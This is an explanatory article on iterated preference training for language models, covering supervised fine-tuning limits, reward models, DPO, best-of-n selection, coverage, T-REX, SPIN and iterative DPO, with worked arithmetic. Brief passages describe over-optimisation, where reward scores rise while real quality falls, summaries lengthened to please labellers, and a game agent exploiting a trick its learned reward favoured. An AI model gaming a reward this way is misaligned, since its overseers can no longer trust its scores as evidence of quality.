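# Iterated preference training: how far generating, ranking and retraining can take a model beyond human demonstrations

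## The training loop and the limit of learning from demonstrations

Iterated preference training improves a language model using judgements about its own outputs. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge ranks them, and a training step makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. Developers then repeat the process with the updated model. The method is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank the answers.

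Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training recipe that became standard with InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people. It then collected comparisons between outputs for about 33,000 prompts, trained a second model to predict those comparisons, and used the second model's scores to train the first on another 31,000 prompts. As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training. The case for these additional steps and rounds rests on a weakness of the first step, training on example answers.

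### Learning by copying

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to any prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y.

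Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote to given prompts. Training raises the probability of each answer token by token, using the same loss as the initial training. The main difference, as Lambert explains, is that developers leave the prompt out of the loss, so that the model practises writing answers and not questions. SFT teaches the model to answer a question about the capital of France, for example, when it might previously have responded with more questions about capitals because lists of questions are common in its training text.

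The loss does not measure the quality of a demonstration, so careful and sloppy answers get equal weight in training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two examples of why a model should not imitate everything people write. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes without making them as often as programmers do. A model should also be aware of a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half of its answers.

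Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the SFT loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the distribution of the demonstrations and the policy. This divergence measures how far the policy is from the demonstrations. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the demonstration distribution, of the logarithm of the output's probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the distributions match. If training brings the divergence to zero, the model's answers on those prompts have the same average quality as the demonstrations. If a gap of ε nats remains, the two averages can differ by at most the width of the quality scale times √(ε/2). On a scale from 0 to 10, a gap of 0.02 nats allows a difference of up to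 one point in either direction.

So better copying brings the model closer to the average, whether it was above or below it. The result covers only the prompts in the training set. Li and colleagues state that it sets no upper bound for prompts the model has not seen, where what the model learned in its initial training also matters.

### Three versions of the ceiling

The data ceiling is the limit on a model's quality that comes from training it only to match demonstrations. The term can refer to at least three different limits, so a claim to have broken the ceiling is uninformative unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

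The lowest limit is the performance of the average demonstrator. If three of ten people write good answers, seven write poor ones, and all write the same number, a model that copies them perfectly writes a good answer three times in ten. The derivation above establishes this limit.

The best demonstrator's score is a higher limit, but a model can sometimes exceed it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a perfect imitator of several experts never outscores the best of them, provided that the experts face the same inputs and contribute equally, because the imitator's score is the average of theirs. But the proof assumes that the model samples answers at the probabilities it has learned. Users can lower the temperature, a setting that shifts sampling towards the most probable output, and this works like a majority vote among the experts. When each expert makes different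 mistakes, the vote removes many of those mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games from an online server, using only games by players below a chosen rating. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players, which the researchers connect to a lack of diversity in its data.

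*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in an artificial setting. The researchers simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts about a fictional world and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. The paper also describes two other ways a model can outperform every individual source. Experts may write mostly about what they know, so that the model learns law from the lawyer and codes from the cryptographer. The model may also combine facts that no single expert knew in full.

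Imitation alone can sometimes produce a model that outperforms each of its demonstrators, so outperforming them does not prove that preference training caused the improvement. However, the voting effect depends on the demonstrators making independent errors. When most of them make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the most probable answer.

The highest of the three limits is the best a person could produce, given skill, time and a reason to try. By definition, no human demonstration can exceed it. It is also the hardest to locate, because nobody has a list of the best answers people could have written but did not.

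*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the ceiling comes from the source of the examples, not from supervised fine-tuning itself. The loss raises the probability of whatever examples it receives, and it works equally well on human answers, the results of a search, or a model's own samples after a filter has removed the bad ones. This seems right to us as a description of the mathematics, and it is useful to see the loop as an attempt to build a better source of examples out of the model and a judge.

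### One round on one prompt

A round starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a user asks it to write a short message telling their landlord that the kitchen tap has been dripping for a week. The model samples two messages. Message A says when the drip began and asks for a repair visit this week. Message B apologises at length for the trouble and never asks for a repair. A person reads both and picks A.

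That choice is a preference judgement. It takes seconds and requires no writing. It is also purely relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen output need not be correct or even good, only better than the alternative.

**The reward model.** Training needs scores for far more messages than anyone will read, so the developers fit a reward model to the judgements. This is usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and output y. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to choices:

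P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two outputs for prompt x, P is the probability that the judge prefers y₁, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If message A scores 1.8 and message B scores 0.4, the difference is 1.4 and the formula gives A about an 80% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over the recorded pairs, where y₁ is the output the judge preferred.

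**The KL penalty.** The next step retrains the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and outputs y that the policy π generates for them. π₀ is the reference model, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the divergence of the policy from that reference, averaged over prompts, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. If the penalty is too weak, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, a failure known as over-optimisation.

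This objective has an exact solution, which is the policy that training aims for. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference model was equally likely to write message A and message B, then with the scores above and β = 1, the ideal policy writes A about four times as often as B. With β = 0.5 the ratio is about sixteen, and with β = 0.1 it is more than a million. A message that the reference model almost never writes still needs a very high score to become common.

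**The DPO loss.** Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the separate reward model. Rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy itself, and putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

L is the loss for one pair, y₁ is the preferred output and y₂ the rejected one; π, π₀, β and σ are defined as above. Each logarithm measures how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of an output relative to the reference model. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of message A and halves that of message B, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms.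 Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both outputs often drops, with the rejected one dropping further, and that the effect on the model's other behaviour is not well understood.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the loop as a short algorithm. Each round samples two outputs per prompt from the latest policy, labels the preferred one, trains a reward model, and optimises the policy against it. The paper collects new labels each round because the retrained policy writes outputs unlike those in the original comparisons, so the old reward model would be scoring a kind of text it was not trained on.

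An early experiment gives some idea of what a single pass can achieve. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own short summaries as demonstrations. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. Human labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model with preference training to the posters' own 70% of the time. Length explained part of this preference, because the labellers liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write them. After a correction for length, the figure was 65%.

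We read this as good evidence that preference training can pass the average demonstrator, but weak evidence that it can pass more skilled ones. Reddit users are not professional summarisers, and OpenAI cautioned that the human summaries were not the best possible and that its models had probably not reached human level. Because of the cost, it also did not test the effect of spending the same money on better demonstrations.

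### Fresh outputs, repeated attempts and the choice of judge

On-policy data are outputs that the current version of the model generated. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sort training methods by whether they sample such data during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in early RLHF, does. DPO in its original form does not, because it trains on a fixed set of pairs, although developers can sample new pairs between rounds. Lambert adds that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for outputs from the same family of models. New outputs do not imply new judgements, since PPO scores its samples with a reward model that may have been trained on old comparisons.

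Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. It distinguishes what a model can do at all from what it does reliably. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts is correct is about 92%. A judge that could find the correct attempt would raise the model's success rate on that problem from 5% to about 92% before any retraining.

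Much therefore depends on the judge, which can be one of three kinds. People can compare almost anything they can read, but they are slow and expensive. The model can rank its own outputs, which costs little but risks building its own errors into the ranking. A checker, a program such as a test suite or proof checker, can decide whether an output is correct if the task defines correctness in a way a program can apply. In mathematics, for instance, developers can pair a right answer with a wrong one and skip the human comparison. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, treats learning from a program and learning against a learned judge as separate branches of post-training. We treat them here as the same loop with different sources of rankings.

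Every version rests on the hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works, but doesn't measure it there. The person with the dripping tap may recognise the ideal message among ten even if they couldn't write it. If that holds generally, the demonstrators' skill no longer limits how good the model can become. How much better can a model then get by generating, ranking and retraining, and what eventually stops the improvement?

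## How selecting among its own outputs takes a model past its demonstrations

A judge can raise the quality of a model's answers without any retraining. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Retraining can later teach the model to produce such answers directly, so the gain from selection is roughly the gain available to a single round of training.

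*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names two conditions for such a gain. The outputs must differ in quality, and the judge's scores must carry some information about those differences. A model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing, even from a perfect judge. The gain, which the paper calls the generation-verification gap, is the average quality of the outputs after reweighting them by the judge's scores, minus the average before. The gap has to be small for a model that is already good. If 99% of its answers are correct, selection can add at most one percentage point.

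### Best-of-n with a perfect judge

Suppose that the quality of a model's answers to a prompt is normally distributed and that the judge always picks the best answer. The best of 4 samples then lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the model's mean, and the best of 16 lies 1.77 above it. The returns diminish quickly, and even the best of 1,000 samples averages only 3.24 above the mean.

Now suppose the model's mean is one standard deviation below the average demonstration. The best of three samples is 0.85 standard deviations above the model's mean, still short of the average demonstration, and the best of four just exceeds it. If the best demonstrator's work is two standard deviations above the average demonstration, it is three above the model's mean, and the model needs about 450 samples to reach it.

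Selection also moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, and KL divergence measures how far. To calculate it, order all possible outputs by quality and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n lands at or below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n outputs. For those outputs ln u averages −1/n, so

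KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 0.64 nats for 4 samples and 1.84 nats for 16. Many researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues, used the formula as the exact divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the good output every time. The formula is close to exact when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n samples, as is the case for most answers longer than a few words. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), Mroueh later extended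 the bound to models with continuous outputs.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that a best-of-n answer beats a fresh sample from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With four samples the limit is 80%, because the fresh sample makes a fifth candidate and each of the five is equally likely to be the best.

Best-of-n gains a lot of reward for how far it moves from the reference model. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gives the highest average reward possible at a given divergence from that model. If quality is normally distributed and the reward equals quality, that solution raises the mean by d standard deviations at a divergence of d²/2 nats. At 0.64 nats it raises the mean by 1.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4. At 1.84 nats it raises the mean by 1.92, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. Picking the best of 4 or 16 samples therefore achieves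 more than 90% of the gain that ideal training could achieve at the same divergence.

### Judges that make mistakes

Real judges misrank outputs, which reduces the gain from selection. In *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) calculated this loss for the case where scores and quality are both normally distributed with correlation ρ. Selection then achieves exactly a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect judge, regardless of the number of samples. The proof splits each output's quality into ρ times its score and a remainder unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score gets the full benefit of the first part, and the remainder averages to zero.

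The table applies this rule to three judges. Gains are in standard deviations of the model's output quality.

| Samples (n) | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, ρ = 0.5 | Gain, ρ = 0.27 | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.88 | 5.91 |

If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with actual quality, a model that starts one standard deviation below its demonstrators needs 28 samples to overtake them, compared with four for a perfect judge. At a correlation of 0.27, it needs more than 5,000. For the same number of samples, a less accurate judge produces the same divergence from the reference model but less improvement.

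The figure of 0.27 comes from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Landesberg checked the scores against reference labels. The correlation over the whole dataset was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But much of this agreement was about which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and selection by GPT-5 captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. The rule from Jiang and colleagues predicts 27%, which is fairly close for data that are certainly not normally distributed. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied.

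Direct comparison worked better than grading each response. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 which of two responses was better, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some pairs contained a deliberately bad response, which makes both results look better than they otherwise would, and the advantage was less reliable in choices among four responses. Still, the result supports collecting preferences between outputs instead of grades.

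More samples do not help if the judge cannot identify the good ones. Jiang and colleagues tested this with models that generate video of physical scenes. On 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark of physical realism, they increased the number of candidates from 4 to 16. The best candidate's score rose by 9.2 points, a large gain for models whose first attempts averaged between 25 and 41. None of three automatic judges reliably chose better videos from the larger pool.

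### Coverage

Selection can only return an output that the model has sampled, and there is no guarantee that a real model will produce outputs of any given quality, however many it samples. The arithmetic above implies that it will because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit.

Selecting among its own outputs can take a model past its demonstrations only if the model gives good outputs enough probability, a condition called coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Block and colleagues (2025) define coverage as the probability that the pre-trained model places on high-quality responses, and show that it is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n and later training to succeed.

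Suppose the ideal message to the landlord about the dripping tap cites the clause in the lease that sets a deadline for repairs, and the model writes such a message once in 1,000 attempts. Sixteen samples will include one only about 1.6% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 3,000 samples. A policy that always cited the clause would diverge from the reference model by at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the model never cites the clause, the judge can't select a message that does. The ideal policy of the previous section can't produce one either, because it only rescales the reference model's probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. In practice, language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so selection depends on whether a good output is likely enough to appear among the samples a developer can generate.

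Pre-training loss is a poor guide to coverage because it averages over all text, and Block and colleagues point out that it can predict later performance badly. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage anyway, and that coverage improves faster than the loss. Demonstrations can also help. A model that has seen a few hundred competent letters to landlords will sample competent letters more often, even if its average letter is worse than the ones it was shown. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore be worth doing even when developers intend to go past the demonstrations, since it gives the judge better candidates.

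Coverage and the judge interact. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that a well-chosen n achieves the best possible result with an imperfect reward model, but only under strict coverage conditions. Too large an n leads to over-optimisation. The fixed correlation in the table leaves this out, so its bottom rows are optimistic for any imperfect judge.

### Extrapolating from ranked games

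Some of the clearest early evidence that rankings can take a system past its demonstrations comes from video games, where the score shows which player did better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) gave their method, T-REX, 12 recordings of each of eight Atari games. The recordings were of computer agents saved at different stages of training, and ranged from bad to mediocre. The researchers ranked the recordings by score, then masked the score on the screen. They trained a neural network to give a higher total reward to clips from the higher-ranked of two recordings, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models for language. They then trained a new agent to maximise the learned reward.

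The new agent beat the best of the 12 recordings in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best recording. A method that imitated the recordings scored below their average in every game. Imitation learns to reproduce what the players did, while T-REX uses the ranking to learn which features of play go with success, and an agent can push those features further than any player in the recordings. T-REX also did not need a complete expert game among its first samples, because reinforcement learning ran for 50 million frames and gave each slightly better game slightly more reward.

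Extrapolation can also fail badly. In Hero, a maze game, the best recording scored 13,235 and the trained agent scored zero. In Q*bert, the agent averaged 32,346 against a best recording of 800, but at least part of that success looks like luck. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the agent had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appeared in none of the recordings.

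Results were more mixed with human players and human judges. With recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best recording in three of five games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600 points. In another test, online workers ranked the agents' recordings by comparing them in pairs. Their majority choices matched the true ranking for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best recording in five of the eight games. The rankings were least accurate in Enduro, where the agent's score fell from 587 to almost zero.

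T-REX outperformed its best demonstrator, which supervised fine-tuning rarely does, but the demonstrators were weak by design. An earlier system by Ibarz and colleagues learned from Q*bert demonstrations that scored as high as 99,450, three times the T-REX result. T-REX also relied on a fixed set of recordings, ranked once. In the method it built on, by Christiano and colleagues (2017), people kept making new comparisons while the agent trained.

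### Summaries that people preferred to their own

The 2020 summarisation study applied the idea to language. Labellers judged imitation-trained and preference-trained models against the same human summaries, so the two methods can be compared directly. They preferred the 12-billion-parameter imitation model's summary to the Reddit poster's own 43% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summary 61% of the time. The imitation model was therefore slightly below the average demonstration, as we would expect from good but imperfect imitation.

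With a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were preferred to the posters' summaries 65% of the time. If quality is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the model's mean is roughly half a standard deviation higher. A perfect judge would gain more than that, on average, by picking the better of two human summaries.

The labellers were about 80 contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour, trained over video calls, and checked regularly for agreement with its researchers. In an earlier project, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the models had learned to write summaries like those. The closer supervision makes it more likely that the preferences reflect quality. The result also held for news articles, which were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. Without any preference training on news,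 the 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that labellers rated above human reference summaries of similar length.

The study clearly shows that the model passed the average demonstrator, but not that it passed the best ones. OpenAI found that the model's best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human summaries. However, that prediction came from the reward model that the policy was trained to satisfy, so we would expect a high score whether or not the summaries were that good. Labellers gave the model's Reddit summaries a perfect overall score on a seven-point scale 45% of the time, and they still found inaccuracies.

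### Better writing than the annotators'

Three years later, Touvron and colleagues at Meta made a bolder claim in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the company's open-weight chat models. Many of the team had at first favoured demonstrations, because a written answer contains more information than a choice between two answers. They came to think preferences worked better, for two reasons.

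Even skilled annotators write unevenly, and a model trained to copy them learns their bad answers as well as their good ones. Annotators agree more when they compare two answers than when they write their own, so the reward model quickly learns to give poor answers low scores. The paper shows the worst answers disappearing as training progresses. If the quality of a model's outputs is normally distributed and training removes the bottom half, the mean rises by 0.8 standard deviations, but the best outputs get no better. Removing bad answers can therefore take a model past the average demonstrator without taking it past the best one.

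The other reason is that RLHF could take a model past the best demonstrator. The team wrote that a model may explore ways of writing that the best annotators would not think of, and that people can still recognise the result as better, much as people who cannot paint can criticise a painting. They held that where language models write better than human annotators, the fundamental cause is RLHF.

The mechanism is plausible and matches the arithmetic of selection, but *Llama 2* presents the claim as a hypothesis and does not test it. A test would compare the model's answers with those of the best annotators, and with those of the same model after equally expensive training on better demonstrations. One of the two works cited in support, by Gilardi and colleagues, compared ChatGPT with crowd workers at labelling text, which is a different skill from writing.

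### A loop that always prefers the demonstration

A model that repeatedly generates outputs and trains on them can surpass its demonstrations only if the judge can prefer the model's output to what a person wrote. A method called SPIN illustrates this, because it runs the same kind of loop but always ranks the human-written response above the model's.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in the demonstration data. The researchers pair each answer with the demonstration for the same prompt and train on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO. The demonstration is always preferred, the model's answer is always rejected, and the model from the previous round is the reference.

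If training finds the exact minimum of this loss, the new probability of an output is proportional to

π(y | x) · [p(y | x) / π(y | x)]^(1/λ)

Here π is the current policy, p is the distribution of the demonstrations, and λ is a positive number that corresponds to β in DPO. Outputs become more likely if the model produces them less often than the demonstrators do, and less likely if it produces them more often. When the two distributions match, the ratio in brackets is 1 for every output and the policy stays the same. The preferred and rejected outputs then come from the same distribution, so any pair is equally likely to occur with its labels swapped, and there is no consistent difference to learn.

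Suppose the demonstrators ask for a repair visit in 60% of their messages to landlords and the model does so in 20%. With λ = 2, the model's rate rises to 38% after one round, 49% after two and 55% after three, and it continues towards 60% in smaller and smaller steps. With λ below 1, the rate would overshoot 60% and the next round would push it back. The formula does not account for which messages work better, so if the model already asked for a visit in 80% of its messages, a round of SPIN would lower that to 71% even if asking more often worked better.

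The gains shrank in the experiment too. Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from data it had already been trained on. Its average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two together about 1.0. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one point. From the second round on, the SPIN model also outscored a version of the same starting model that others had trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4.

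This result is useful because it indicates that supervised fine-tuning had left much of the demonstrations unlearned, but it does not show a model surpassing them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits how much the model can improve, and they suggest changing the target during training to get past that limit. They describe the target as human data, but the dialogues in their dataset came from OpenAI's models, so the model was learning to match another language model that had itself gone through preference training.

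## What retraining and repeating the round add

With best-of-16 sampling, a model writes 16 answers for every one the user sees. Retraining moves that extra computation into training, and the retrained model can then generate the candidates for another round. Using a judge to rank the model's own outputs removes the fixed target that limited SPIN, but repetition still has limits, which depend on the reference model for the KL penalty and on whether new judgements are collected between rounds.

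### Three ways of retraining

The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on its own best outputs. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a method from 2023, works like this:

1. Sample n outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept outputs with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

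ReST (reinforced self-training), from the same year, makes fuller use of each batch of samples. It generates a large set of outputs and fine-tunes on those that score above a threshold. It then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the outputs from the same set that still pass, and samples new outputs only after several such steps.

Both methods discard the losing outputs. A bad output becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) analyzed this effect for a prompt with two possible outputs in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. Under SFT, the probability of the worse output falls at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so it falls about 90 times more slowly at 1% than at 10%. Under DPO with β = 0.1, it falls only about ten times more slowly, because the loss directly lowers the rejected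 output's probability.

Iterative DPO keeps the losers and trains on them:

1. Sample several outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them, and pair a high-scoring output with a lower-scoring one.
3. Train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy, using either the original model or the latest one as the reference.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two rounds of preference training on a model that describes what features respond to. A feature is a pattern in another language model's internal activity. A language model wrote texts that fit each description, and the description's score was the feature's strongest response to any of them. The researchers paired the best description with the best of those that scored clearly lower, so that the rejected one would still be plausible. They dropped features whose candidate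 descriptions all scored about the same. In the second round, the model from the first round wrote the new descriptions and also served as the reference model.

The model had started by imitating descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, those descriptions scored 21 out of 100 on a test of whether texts written from a description trigger the feature it describes. After two rounds, the trained model scored 46, ahead of GPT-5 at 39 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 40. The test closely resembles the score used in training, which favours the trained model. Still, the model clearly surpassed the source of its demonstrations on a task that a program can judge.

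Online reinforcement learning shortens the round until it covers only a small batch of prompts:

1. Sample outputs for the batch from the current policy.
2. Score each output with the reward model and apply the KL penalty.
3. Compare each score with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy normally scores on that prompt.
4. Make outputs above the baseline slightly more likely and outputs below it slightly less likely.
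5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy, often thousands of times.

PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no second network, because it samples a group of outputs for each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If every output in the group gets the same score, each score equals the baseline and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when good outputs are rare.

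### Repetition under a fixed reward

Suppose that the reward r stays the same throughout, and that each round reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Write π_t for the policy after t rounds, so that π₀ is the original model. If each round measures the penalty from the model of the previous round, then

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Every round multiplies the probability of an output by the same factor before rescaling, so after T rounds

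π_T(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(T·r(x, y)/β)

A single round with the penalty β/T gives exactly the same policy as T rounds with the penalty β, so one round at β = 0.2 is equivalent to five rounds at β = 1.

If every round measures the penalty from π₀ instead, the solution is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) each time, so an exact repeat of the first round changes nothing.

Suppose a prompt has one kind of good answer, which earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. The model initially gives the good answer 1% of the time, β is 1, and the reference is always the latest model. Each round then multiplies the odds of the good answer by e, or about 2.7.

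| Rounds completed | Share of good answers | Chance that 16 samples include a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 68% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 95% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 60.0% | over 99.9% |

The model cited the lease in only one of 1,000 attempts at the landlord message, and it would take seven rounds for that share to pass 50%. If the model has no chance of writing an answer at the start, more rounds won't change that.

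Training once with a weaker penalty could replace the repetition in theory, but it works badly in practice. The exact solution assumes that training takes every possible output into account, while real training uses only the outputs it samples. As the last column of the table shows, 16 samples from the original model include a good answer for only about one prompt in seven. For the other six, the judge has no good answer to choose, so the model improves on them only if what it learned from the seventh carries over. Early rounds make good outputs common enough for later rounds to learn from, and after three rounds 95% of prompts yield a good answer.

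The number of samples saved is easy to calculate for RAFT with a perfect judge and perfect copying. After one round, a single output is as good as a best-of-n output, so it falls at or below quantile u of the original model's outputs with probability uⁿ. The best of n new samples does so with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, as would the best of n² samples from the original model. Two rounds of best-of-16 therefore match best-of-256, with 32 samples per prompt instead of 256. In the example above, the probability of the good answer would rise from 1% to 15% after one round and 92% after two. The divergence from the original model also rises, from 1.8 nats after one round to 4.5 after two, and the second round would amplify any consistent bias in the judge in the same way.

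Xu and colleagues use the same logic to bound the effect of repeated training. The gap in coverage after T rounds of K samples is at most the starting gap times (1 − p)^(KT), which is the chance that all KT samples miss an output of probability p. With p at 1% and 16 samples per round, this bound shrinks by about 15% each round. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes preference training on fresh outputs as reshaping what a model already produces more than extending it.

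Repeating the round also lets people or programs judge the new outputs, and the reward can then change. The derivation leaves out this benefit because it holds r fixed.

### Repeating with a fixed reference

Many developers keep the original model as the reference throughout. Their later rounds can still help because a real round does not reach the exact solution. If it did, the derivation suggests that later rounds would do nothing. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed a version of iterative DPO in which each round samples pairs from the latest policy, obtains new preferences, and trains with the original model as the reference. The target policy stays the same, but each round brings the trained policy closer to it, so the next round's samples include more of the outputs whose ranking matters.

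They proved that, for a simplified class of models and a large enough batch in each round, the number of comparisons needed grows only with ln(1/ε), where ε is the remaining error. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the original model's outputs needs a number of comparisons that grows with 1/ε². Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes twice as many comparisons with fresh outputs, but 100 times as many with only the original model's outputs.

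Both figures are multiplied by the same coverage term, so a model that rarely produces good outputs is hard to train either way. The proof also assumes that the judge supplies new, unbiased preferences in every round. Kim and colleagues also showed that a mixture of outputs designed before training can reach the target in two rounds, so the number of rounds matters less than how informative the comparisons are. In their experiments on language models, iterative DPO beat offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

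### Online and offline training compared

Online training samples outputs from the current policy as it goes, while offline training uses a fixed set. Online training usually works better, which is surprising when the reward model that scores its new outputs was fitted to the same human comparisons that offline training starts from.

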